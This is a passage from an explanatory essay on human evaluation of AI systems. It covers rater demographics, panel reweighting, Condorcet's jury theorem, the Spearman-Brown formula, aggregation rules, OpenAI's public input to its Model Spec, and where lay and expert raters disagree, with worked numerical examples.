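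*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing raters' demographic groups helps a model predict their ratings, using about 112,000 toxicity ratings from 5,002 people in Kumar's dataset. The basic model learned each person's habits from their earlier ratings. Adding components for people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve its predictions, and worked no better than adding components for randomly assigned groups.

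The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. An important limit of the experiment is that the basic model had already seen how each person rated other comments, so a group label could add little. The label might still have helped predict ratings by someone the model had not seen before.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict raters' judgments from the text and each rater's age, gender, race and education. They used five datasets, including the 350 DICES conversations. For raters whose other judgments were in the training data, the demographic details improved predictions a little, but an arbitrary ID number for each rater improved them far more. Most of the benefit of the demographic details came from raters with a unique combination of them, which could work like an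 ID number. For raters who were not in the training data, the details gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

These findings are compatible with the group differences in the image study. Suppose both groups' scores for an image follow bell curves, with Black raters' average slightly higher, so that a random Black rater gives a higher score than a random white rater 57% of the time. Using race to guess which of the two was stricter would then give the wrong answer 43% of the time. But averaging reduces the effect of individual differences without reducing the group difference. A panel of five Black raters would have a higher average than a panel of five white raters about 65% of the time, and with 100 people on each panel, about 96% of the time.

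The car-chase study shows the same thing. Kahan and colleagues measured race, income, region, politics, values and other characteristics, which together explained only about 11% of the variation in opinions about the use of force. Yet most people like Ron would have reached the opposite verdict from most people like Linda.

So an evaluator has good reason to care about a panel's composition, but not to treat one Black rater as representative of Black users or to replace a missing rater with a guess based on demographics. The two prediction studies also leave open how much background matters when the content concerns the raters' own group. Kumar's data cover toxicity in general, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect group labels to be more useful for content that mentions those groups, which may include the conversation about lynching.

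### Neutrality in the eyes of partisans

Raters' politics may distort their verdicts on most standards, but for political neutrality, the public's perception may itself be the standard. The Trump administration wants AI to be "free from ideological bias", but as the political scientist Andrew Hall pointed out in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, it had not yet explained how to define or measure such bias.

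Hall and two colleagues, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, let users be the judges. They showed 10,007 Americans pairs of anonymised answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics and asked about the answers' slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards the Democrats. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The pattern did not hold for every topic. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. (Developers have since replaced the models in the study, so the rankings are out of date.)

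The agreement between the parties is the most persuasive part of the result, because it means the direction of the perceived slant doesn't depend on how many Democrats were on the panel. An overall average would be much weaker evidence. Suppose people rate an answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and Republicans give it −3 on average while Democrats give it +1. A panel with equal numbers of each would average −1, slightly left of centre. A panel that was three-quarters Democratic would average 0, and the developer could report that the answer was neutral even though neither party sees it that way. Shifting the answer to the right until Republicans were satisfied would make it look more slanted to Democrats.

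Developers can reduce perceived slant quite easily by instructing models to be neutral. In a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), people saw less slant in the answers when models were given this instruction, especially Republicans. The answers also became more ambivalent, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

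Ambivalence is often appropriate on questions of values, such as how to weigh privacy against security, and the study mostly used topics of this kind. It can be a fault on questions of fact, such as when a politician makes a false claim about crime figures. A chatbot that corrects the claim may look biased to the politician's supporters, and one that says opinions differ may look fairer to them even though it is less accurate.

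### Reweighting a panel

When a panel's makeup differs from the target population's, an evaluator can give some raters' answers more weight than others. Kahan and colleagues did this for their overall percentages because their sample had too few African Americans.

The conversation about lynching shows how much it can matter. The published counts imply that 64% of the raters who were neither white nor Black called it unsafe. Suppose a company hires 100 people through a crowd-work platform, and they answer at the same rates as the DICES raters. The platform's mix in this table is invented, and the population's mix is roughly that of American adults:

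| Raters | Said "unsafe" | Share of platform panel | Contribution | Share of population | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 36% | 40% | 14.4 | 60% | 21.6 |
| Black | 70% | 25% | 17.5 | 12% | 8.4 |
| All others | 64% | 35% | 22.4 | 28% | 17.9 |
| Total "unsafe" | | | 54.3% | | 47.9% |

Each contribution is the percentage who said "unsafe" multiplied by the group's share. If the company fails any reply that more than half the panel calls unsafe, this reply fails with the platform's panel and passes after reweighting, even though nobody has changed their mind about it.

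To get the second total from the platform's panel, the company divides each group's share of the population by its share of the panel. Each white rater then counts as 60/40, or 1.5 people, each Black rater as 12/25, or 0.48, and each of the others as 28/35, or 0.8. Unequal weights make the result less precise. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted raters that would give the same precision is

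*n*ₑ = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

where *w* is each rater's weight. For this panel, the formula gives 100² / 118.2, or about 85, so the company has in effect lost 15 raters.

The percentages in the first column are also uncertain. The 36% comes from only 25 white raters, whose answers carry 60% of the weight in the reweighted result. If the company relied on the DICES answers alone, its 47.9% would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so the company could not tell whether most American adults would call the reply unsafe.

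Careful weighting still leaves several problems. The company can't give more weight to people who aren't on the panel, so if nobody on it is over 70, that age group's views are missing. If only two members are over 70, heavy weights make their individual opinions stand in for the whole age group's. Weighting also assumes that the people in each group who signed up think like those who didn't. Older people who do paid tasks online may be unusually comfortable with technology, and giving them more weight would not correct for that.

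The company also can't correct for characteristics it hasn't recorded. A panel that matches the population on race and age may still contain too many liberals or daily chatbot users. In the study of perceived slant, a panel that matched the population on race but not on politics could have given a misleading average. Weighting on more characteristics helps only up to a point, because the groups soon become very small.

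Quality checks can also change a panel's makeup. Among the 123 Americans who rated the DICES conversations, the researchers removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. One warning sign, Homan and colleagues write, was an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters. They then inspected each flagged rater's answers by hand, a sensible precaution because people with a rare but sincere view also disagree with others a lot. An automatic filter would remove these people along with the careless raters, and weighting the remaining ratings could not restore their views.

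It is better to recruit extra people from small groups, as the DICES and image studies did, and to use weights only for the overall figure. This costs more than taking whoever signs up first, but if the company also publishes each group's answers, readers can recalculate the result for a different population.

Someone must still decide which population the standard refers to. Weighting the ratings of the lynching conversation to match American adults cuts Black raters' share of the verdict from 25% to 12%. That is correct if the company wants to know what a typical adult would say, but it would be a mistake if the company had promised that its chatbot would not demean the people its replies are about. Most of the weight would go to raters whom that promise does not protect in this case.

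## Turning many verdicts into one

Weights determine how much each rater counts, but an evaluator still needs a rule for combining the answers. Evaluators usually take a majority vote. The best-known argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each rater picks the correct answer with the same probability *p*, and one rater's mistakes have no connection with another's. If *p* is above one half, a larger panel's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller panel's, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows. For an odd number of raters *n*, that chance is

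P = Σ C(*n*, *m*) *p*ᵐ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, summed over *m* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where *m* is the number of raters who are right and C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to pick *m* raters out of *n*.

Adding two raters to an odd-numbered panel can change its verdict only if that verdict rests on a single vote and both new raters vote against it. Suppose each rater is right with probability *p*, and the original votes are tied until the last rater decides. The new pair corrects the verdict if the last rater is wrong and both new raters are right, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*². They make a correct verdict wrong if the last rater is right and they are both wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)². The first probability is larger when *p* is above one half and smaller when *p* is below it, so each extra pair makes the panel more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second.

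The table shows how often the majority is right:

| Raters | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 52% of the time | Each right 48% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 84% | 54% | 46% |
| 15 | 95% | 56% | 44% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 66% | 34% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 90% | 10% |
| 1,701 | over 99.9% | 95% | 5% |

A majority vote of 15 raters is right about 95% of the time if each rater is right 70% of the time. If each is right only 52% of the time, it takes about 1,700 raters to reach the same reliability. At 48%, a majority vote of those 1,700 would be wrong about 95% of the time, and the evaluator would do better to ask one person. It is also hard to tell whether raters are right more or less than half the time, because a hundred test items with known answers are too few to distinguish a rater who is right 52% of the time from one who is right 48% of the time.

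### Mistakes that raters share

Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, secret voting stops people from influencing one another, but their votes remain correlated if they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same distracting conditions.

Suppose lay raters check a chatbot's medical answers. One answer in five repeats a popular myth, and the raters judge those correctly only 30% of the time. They judge the rest correctly 80% of the time, so their overall accuracy is 70%. Condorcet's formula, applied to that 70%, gives a panel of 15 an accuracy of 95%, but the panel would actually be right about 81% of the time. A panel of a thousand would be right 80% of the time, because it would get nearly all the ordinary answers right and nearly all the myths wrong.

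One response is to apply the theorem separately to each kind of answer, since the raters' remaining mistakes within each kind may be unrelated. But this exposes a kind on which raters do worse than chance, and there adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a general dilemma. The more shared causes an analyst accounts for, the more plausible it is that the remaining errors are independent, but the less plausible it is that raters beat chance in every situation. The entry therefore favours the claim that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones and rejects the stronger claim that huge groups are infallible.

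### The Spearman-Brown formula

Many panels give scores instead of choosing between two answers, and evaluators usually average them. The Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910, predicts how reliable the average will be:

*r*ₖ = *k r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ is the reliability of one rater's scores and *k* is the number of raters. The formula treats each score as the sum of a part shared by raters of this kind and a part specific to the individual. *r*₁ is the share of the variance in single scores that comes from the shared part. Averaging the scores of *k* raters leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by *k*.

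Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, analysed an archive in which about 80 trained raters scored 140 short recordings of people speaking English, mostly as a second language. For fluency, the reliability of a single rater was only 0.371. The formula gives the reliability of the average as

(80 × 0.371) / (1 + 79 × 0.371) = 29.68 / 30.31 = 0.979

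This prediction matches the panel's measured reliability exactly, but only because Uehara derived the 0.371 from that measurement. The average correlation between pairs of raters is a better check. It was 0.40, which also predicts a panel reliability of about 0.98. By the same formula, three raters at 0.371 would reach 0.64, five would reach 0.75, and it would take 16 to reach 0.90.

None of this shows that the scores are valid, because the common part includes any mistake or prejudice that the raters share. The archive also has scores for nine other qualities, such as logicality, and the panel's reliability was about 0.98 for each. Yet a measure that Uehara built mainly from pauses and speed of speech, with no information about the argument, correlated 0.69 with the logicality scores and 0.77 with the fluency scores. Fluent speakers may also have argued more logically, or their fluency may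 have impressed the raters so much that they gave higher scores for everything, and a reliability of 0.98 is compatible with both explanations.

### More items or more raters

A team with a budget of 1,000 ratings could have one rater judge each of 1,000 chatbot replies, or 20 raters judge each of 50 replies. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, investigated which split better identifies which of two AI models is closer to human judgment.

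The simulations used real ratings from four sources: Kumar's collection of toxicity ratings; the 350 DICES conversations; D3code, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries judged whether texts were offensive; and 2,000 tweets about jobs. For each source, the simulations included a human panel, a model A whose answers followed the same pattern as the panel's, and a model B whose answers contained extra noise. A good evaluation should find that A is better. The simulations varied the number of items and the number of raters per item to find the smallest total number of ratings that gave a statistically significant result.

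The best division depended on how they compared the models with the panel. One method compared only the most common answer to each item, and another compared the full spread of answers. With a noise level of 30%, the results for three of the sources were:

| Source | Most common answer: ratings needed | Best number of raters per item | Full spread: ratings needed | Best number of raters per item |
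|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

Extra raters helped little with the first method because the simulation also gave each model more answers per item. Combining many answers by majority vote hides the noise in the answers of model B, the worse model, so it looks closer to the better one. The exception was a question about tweets with 12 possible answers, where 100 raters per item worked best even with this method.

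In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's summary of the study, Korn and Welty (2026) advise teams to add items if they only want to know whether a model matches the majority, and to add raters if they care about the range of opinion. They say the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and reliable results often need more than ten, but about 1,000 ratings can be enough if a team divides them well between items and raters.

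The advice about direction is more convincing than the numbers. Five hundred ratings at 80 per item cover only six conversations. Six were enough in the simulation because model B was a little worse on every item. A real chatbot might fail only on questions about drug interactions, and six conversations could easily include no such questions. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try other patterns of noise or check their results by collecting new ratings.

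The simulation also treated the raters of each item as new people, although in practice the same people rate many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by resampling real raters and tracking who had rated what. In the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed to compare models by their most common answers rose from 500 to 2,500. For DICES, 1,000 ratings were still enough to compare models by the spread of their answers at the 30% noise level. At the 20% level, that comparison took 2,500 ratings, and even 50,000 were too few to separate the models by their most common answers.

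An earlier study, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It reports that rating a set of documents once each gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice each. But it compared one rating per document with two, and its data contained only three ratings per item, so it provides little evidence about panels of 20 or 100.

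Small panels are still common. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), five people judged each of about 30,000 chatbot replies. They could answer only yes or no to whether a reply was reasonable, because people in pilot studies had struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another. Five raters may be enough to compare models across thousands of replies, but they reveal little about any single reply. If three out of five call it reasonable, the share of similar people who would agree could be between about 15% and 95%.

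### Majorities, means, thresholds and juries

Suppose 100 people score two chatbot replies from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very harmful). Everyone gives the first reply a 1. For the second, 75 people give a 0 and 25 give a 4. If a score of 2 or more counts as calling the reply harmful, the common aggregation rules give these results:

| Rule | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Not harmful | Not harmful |
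| Mean | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Threshold (fail if 20% call it harmful) | Pass | Fail |
| Full distribution | 100 people at 1 | 75 people at 0, 25 at 4 |
| Chosen jury | Not harmful | Depends on who is on the jury |

A majority vote and a mean score both make the replies look identical, although a quarter of the panel found the second reply very harmful. Taking the mean also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, which raters may not have intended.

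Majority rule has a special claim to fairness. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one extra vote break a tie. But treating the options alike is a weakness when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If wrongly releasing a harmful reply is worse than wrongly blocking a harmless one, it makes sense to require less than half the votes to block a reply, though May's theorem can't be used to work out how much less.

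A threshold also helps little with very few raters. Suppose a fifth of the public would find a reply harmful. A majority vote of five random people would pass it 94% of the time. A rule that fails any reply flagged by at least one of the five would catch it 67% of the time, but would also fail 23% of the replies that only one person in 20 would find harmful.

Publishing the full distribution avoids these losses and lets readers apply their own threshold. However, it does not produce a decision, and it mixes sincere disagreement with careless answers. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, criticise both discarding all disagreement and treating every answer as equally valid, since people make some mistakes even on questions of opinion. They recommend using clear instructions, practice rounds and short sessions to reduce mistakes, and keeping the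 disagreement that remains.

When a rule has several parts, the order in which an evaluator combines the answers can change the verdict. In the earlier example of sweetened cereal, the school had to ban the meal because 12 of 20 people marked at least one forbidden feature. But no single feature got more than eight marks, so if the school had first taken a majority vote on each feature, it would have allowed the meal based on the same answers. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox.

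The last row of the table comes from *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022), which proposed that developers should choose openly whose judgment decides a case. The developer of a toxicity filter might specify a jury of 12 with six women and four Black members. A model trained on many people's past ratings predicts how individual raters would label a new comment, and the system combines the predictions for raters who fit the specification. In a trial, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the filter's decisions. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) extended the idea with a model that identifies the group a text might offend and then predicts how members of that group would rate it.

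A chosen jury suits a standard that refers to particular people, such as a promise not to demean the group a joke is about. Its verdict is still a prediction, and the studies by Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that such predictions depend mostly on an individual's earlier ratings, because demographic details alone add little. A developer could also try several juries and keep the one that gives the most convenient answer, so it should choose the jury before seeing the results. Reporting only the jury's verdict can also hide a minority view, just as it can with a larger panel.

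### How many people would be misled

*Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes the main metaphysical assumption behind theorems like Condorcet's as the assumption that an objectively correct answer exists. Questions of fact meet this condition. For example, a drug dose is either safe or not, and there is no reason to keep the individual mistakes that a majority vote removes.

A legal test about an ordinary person is different, because the law is often concerned with individual mistakes. Suppose an advertisement for a health chatbot misleads 30% of its readers. If a panel of 15 readers votes on what the advertisement promises, the majority will be wrong only 5% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 will almost never be wrong. Condorcet's result, which makes large panels so good at questions of fact, here hides the readers who were misled. An evaluator who reports the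 panel's verdict will conclude that readers understand the advertisement. But if a million people see it, 300,000 will believe something false, and the company could well lose under the Federal Trade Commission's "significant minority" test.

The same problem arises with generated video. In the larger of the two video studies described earlier, 62.5% of judgments were correct. If all clips were equally hard and viewers' mistakes were unrelated, the majority of 101 viewers would classify more than 99% of clips correctly. A company could then say truthfully that its panel had detected nearly all the fakes, even though a person watching alone would be wrong three times in eight. (How to measure an individual's ability to tell real from fake is the subject of a later section.)

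There are good reasons not to treat the percentage of people misled as the legal answer, but they don't justify hiding it. The legal test is "a reasonable person", not a percentage of the public. In EU consumer law, the test is the average consumer's typical reaction, and a majority verdict is a fair guide to that. The 30% who misread the advertisement may also include people who barely looked at it, whom a court would not consider reasonable. But a judge who knows the 30% figure can ask whether those people were careless, and can still see what the typical reaction was. From the majority verdict alone, the judge couldn't work out how many people were misled.

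For tests of this kind, an evaluator should collect enough ratings of each item to estimate the share of people it misleads, and publish that share with its margin of error. If the company needs a single decision on whether to run the advertisement, it can set a threshold before seeing the results and explain its choice, which can't be derived from Condorcet's theorem.

### Public input to OpenAI's Model Spec

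Developers also use panels to help write standards. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and asked them to rank four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts. It chose prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. A language model ranked the same replies according to the Spec, which the participants did not read, and OpenAI compared its rankings with theirs.

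People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and especially often on principles about honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

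The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two participants agreed with each other. It also depends on the model that applied the Spec. OpenAI notes that developers had trained this model partly on human preference data, which probably affected how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model having learned what people like rather than from the written rules matching public opinion.

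OpenAI also concentrated on preferences that participants shared, and never asked them whether they approved of the final proposals. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion but had no authority over the result. This limited role may be appropriate, since they judged individual replies without considering wider risks such as mass political persuasion, but it limits what OpenAI can claim about public endorsement of the Spec. OpenAI has since said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in this kind of public feedback.

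A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), shows more clearly what happens to disagreement when judgments become a written rule. It published the criteria that participants in the same project had rated or written for each prompt, such as "give both sides" or "warn about the legal risks". Participants scored criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, some of which contradict each other. A shorter version keeps up to four that are highly rated and compatible.

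One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to explain the Islamic context. The short version doesn't mention religion, so its readers wouldn't learn that participants had disagreed about it. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views in their panel.

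Even the full version loses information about disagreement when the researchers turn it into a score. They multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If half the participants rate a criterion 8 and the other half rate it −8, the average is zero, and the criterion affects the score no more than one that everybody considers irrelevant.

To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, including 297 new participants, to rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. The scores put pairs of replies in the same order as the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time, but they predicted an individual's choice between two replies only a little over 60% of the time. Chance would give 50% for both. A developer who reported only the first figure would overstate how often the criteria match what a particular user wants. Hitzig and colleagues write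 that there is no single correct way to aggregate preferences. For prompts that split the participants, they suggest reporting results for different subgroups or weightings.

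## Where lay and expert raters part

Suppose a chatbot suggests a diet to someone with kidney disease, and a panel of lay people likes the answer while a panel of dietitians rates it poorly. The dietitians may have noticed an error, such as a food with too much potassium. They may have noticed the same things as the lay people but cared more about exact quantities and less about whether the plan is easy to follow. Or they may dislike the style because it isn't how dietitians write.

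Experts are clearly better judges when they notice errors that lay raters miss. If the standard is "safe", a potassium risk matters whether or not lay raters know about it. It is less clear that experts' priorities or tastes should count for more when the standard is about what ordinary people understand, believe or accept, because the public isn't wrong about those matters just because it disagrees with a profession.

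*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argue that expert intuition deserves trust only when the field contains regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. A doctor may learn from the patient that a dose was wrong, but a writing teacher who misjudges a story hears mostly from other writers and editors, whose feedback can make tastes more alike without making them more correct.

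### Criteria from experts and from users

For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services. Participants read three requests to a chatbot, such as one for help losing weight, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI answers to each request and could revise or add criteria.

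One dietitian wrote that any cereal the chatbot recommended should have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre. Another ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting. Lay users asked for a full list of ingredients, examples of suitable foods and plain language. The dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria about diet safety before seeing any answers and 2.0 afterwards. The lay users wrote none at either stage. No lay user wrote a criterion about whether the mathematical concepts were right, either.

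Szymanski and colleagues conclude that lay users care more than experts about whether an answer is easy to understand. In nutrition, that was true only before the participants had seen any answers. Afterwards, the dietitians wrote an average of 4.2 criteria about ease of understanding, and the lay users wrote 1.8. With five people in each group, one dietitian who wrote many criteria could account for much of that difference, but it suggests that experts notice unclear writing when they see it. It is more worrying that the lay users wrote no criteria about safety, because at least one of the answers they read recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful.

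Lay and expert raters can agree on how well an answer does on each criterion and still reach different verdicts, because they weight the criteria differently. Suppose both groups give one diet plan 9 out of 10 for precision and 5 for clarity, and another plan 7 for precision and 9 for clarity. If dietitians give precision 70% of the weight, the first plan wins by 7.8 to 7.6. If lay users give it 40%, the second wins by 8.2 to 6.6. An evaluator can't settle this by asking which group knows more, unless the dietitians' weights depend on a fact, such as how often imprecise advice makes patients ill.

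Developers increasingly write experts' criteria into a rubric, a list of requirements that an AI judge can apply to thousands of answers. Goldfarb and colleagues describe how their company, Forum AI, does this for AI answers about the news. Senior experts explain how they would assess particular answers, and staff turn the explanations into written standards. Other experts use the standards to label a set of examples, and engineers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the labels. On neutrality, the experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72. The AI judge's F1 score against their consensus was 0.86, where F1 combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect match.

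The company's own figures show that people and software can apply the standard consistently, but not that the public would call the same answers neutral. Hall also worked on the survey described earlier, in which Democrats and Republicans themselves judged the slant of AI answers. An expert rubric is a good way to check whether a news answer cites reliable sources, but a developer who claims that both parties see its answers as fair needs a survey like that one.

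### Lay trust in inaccurate medical answers

The case for experts is strongest in medicine. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions that people had put to doctors on a health website, and used GPT-3, an early language model, to generate its own answers. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help, but the doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube.

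Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers sorted the answers into high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups. They then showed 96 lay people ten answers each without saying who had written them. The lay people called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers, though the gap between the last two could be due to chance. They were about as willing to follow low-accuracy AI advice as advice from a doctor.

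Approval from these raters is almost useless as a check on accuracy. If half of a chatbot's answers had low accuracy, an answer that one of these raters approved would still have a 48% chance of being a low-accuracy one.

The study probably makes the lay raters look more gullible than they were. It put an answer in the low-accuracy group even if three physicians rated it "maybe" accurate and the fourth rated it accurate. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Three of them then rated the doctors' answers and scored the AI's as significantly less accurate, while six other physicians who didn't know the sources found no significant difference. Experts can therefore be prejudiced against AI answers, so an evaluator should hide the source from them. Today's models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3, so the study is weak evidence about current chatbots. But rarer and subtler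 errors would probably be even harder for lay raters to catch.

Medical experts can agree with each other less than lay people do. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), lay raters who judged whether evidence supported a medical claim reached a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.22 for biomedical experts. Choosing the lay panel for its higher agreement would still have been a mistake, because the experts' combined verdicts were closer to those of the study's own trained annotators, and the experts could confirm a claim that the lay raters could not.

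### Empathy as experts see it and as people feel it

Empathy is harder to classify, because whether a reply is empathic can be a question about technique or about somebody's feelings. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Three communication experts, crowd workers and three language models rated the replies on 21 questions, such as how far a reply validated the other person's emotions.

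The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The median was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its detailed results support 0.33.) The crowd was also more generous, giving higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

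In one conversation, the helper wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts thought this dismissed the other person's feelings by treating a personal problem as something everybody has. One crowd worker agreed, but three others thought the reply validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding.

*Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (Northwestern University, 2026) reports that AI models judge empathy almost as well as experts and much better than non-experts. This is a fair summary if the experts' ratings are the standard. But some questions asked how far a reply would make the person with the problem feel understood or accepted, and in one set of conversations those people had rated this themselves. On six of the nine questions for that set, non-experts came closer than experts to those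 people's own ratings, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11.

Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the people seeking help may both have rated replies too generously out of politeness, which would make their scores similar even if they didn't really agree. That is possible, but it doesn't give an evaluator who wants to know whether users feel understood a reason to prefer the experts. Asking the users would be better than relying on either the crowd or the experts.

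Lay people and experts may also agree more on which reply is better than on how good each one is. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, a later paper by the same group (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), participants reliably recognised replies that met the experts' criteria as expressing more empathy. A panel of lay people may therefore be good enough to compare two chatbots even if its absolute scores are too generous.

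### Trained writers and general readers

Professional taste is clearest in fiction. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked 28 writers from leading American master's programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models received the same instructions and sample texts. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

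The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which means that they trained it further, in this case on the complete works of one author at a time. They did this for 30 living authors and repeated the comparison. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage:

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, AI with instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Better writing, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |
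| Closer to the author's style, AI with instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |

The paper reports these results mainly as odds ratios, which look more dramatic. It gives 0.13 for how the trained writers judged the writing quality of AI given only instructions, and describes ratios like this as a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing. But the paper divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, which corresponds to choosing the AI passage about 27% of the time. The same conversion reproduces the paper's percentages for the fine-tuned model.

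Before fine-tuning, the two groups came down on opposite sides about which passages were better written. Their explanations help to show why. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, found that lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and the inner lives of characters. The trained writers also marked down passages with typical signs of AI writing, such as clichés, which fine-tuning largely removed. (Experience in recognising AI text is a separate skill, which the next section discusses.)

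The trained writers agreed with each other about quality much more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 versus 0.08 before fine-tuning and 0.67 versus 0.12 afterwards. They may have been seeing real merits and faults, but it is equally possible that similar programmes had taught them to like the same things. The human passages they compared with the AI ones were also written by people from those programmes. The level of agreement can't show which explanation is right, and there is no independent outcome, such as a patient's recovery in medicine, to check their judgments against.

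The right panel therefore depends on the claim. A literary magazine that wants stories its editors will admire should ask people like the trained writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues are interested in copyright law, where whether a company may copy books without permission depends partly on how the copying affects the market for them. General readers are better evidence of that effect because they buy most of the books. The paper also mentions a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the AI's, although people who take such a quiz are not a random sample of book buyers.

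### Crowds that match fact-checkers

Experts don't always have the advantage on questions of fact. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers each research 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking, while 1,128 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk read only the headlines and opening sentences. The fact-checkers' ratings of the articles' accuracy correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. The average rating from 22 lay people, balanced by party and told who had published the article, correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.66.

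The comparison slightly favors the lay raters, because an average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than one fact-checker's and so easier to match. If the three were about equally consistent, a correlation of 0.66 with their average implies only about 0.57 with any one of them, slightly less than the 0.62 the fact-checkers achieved with each other. That is still impressive for people who had not read the articles.

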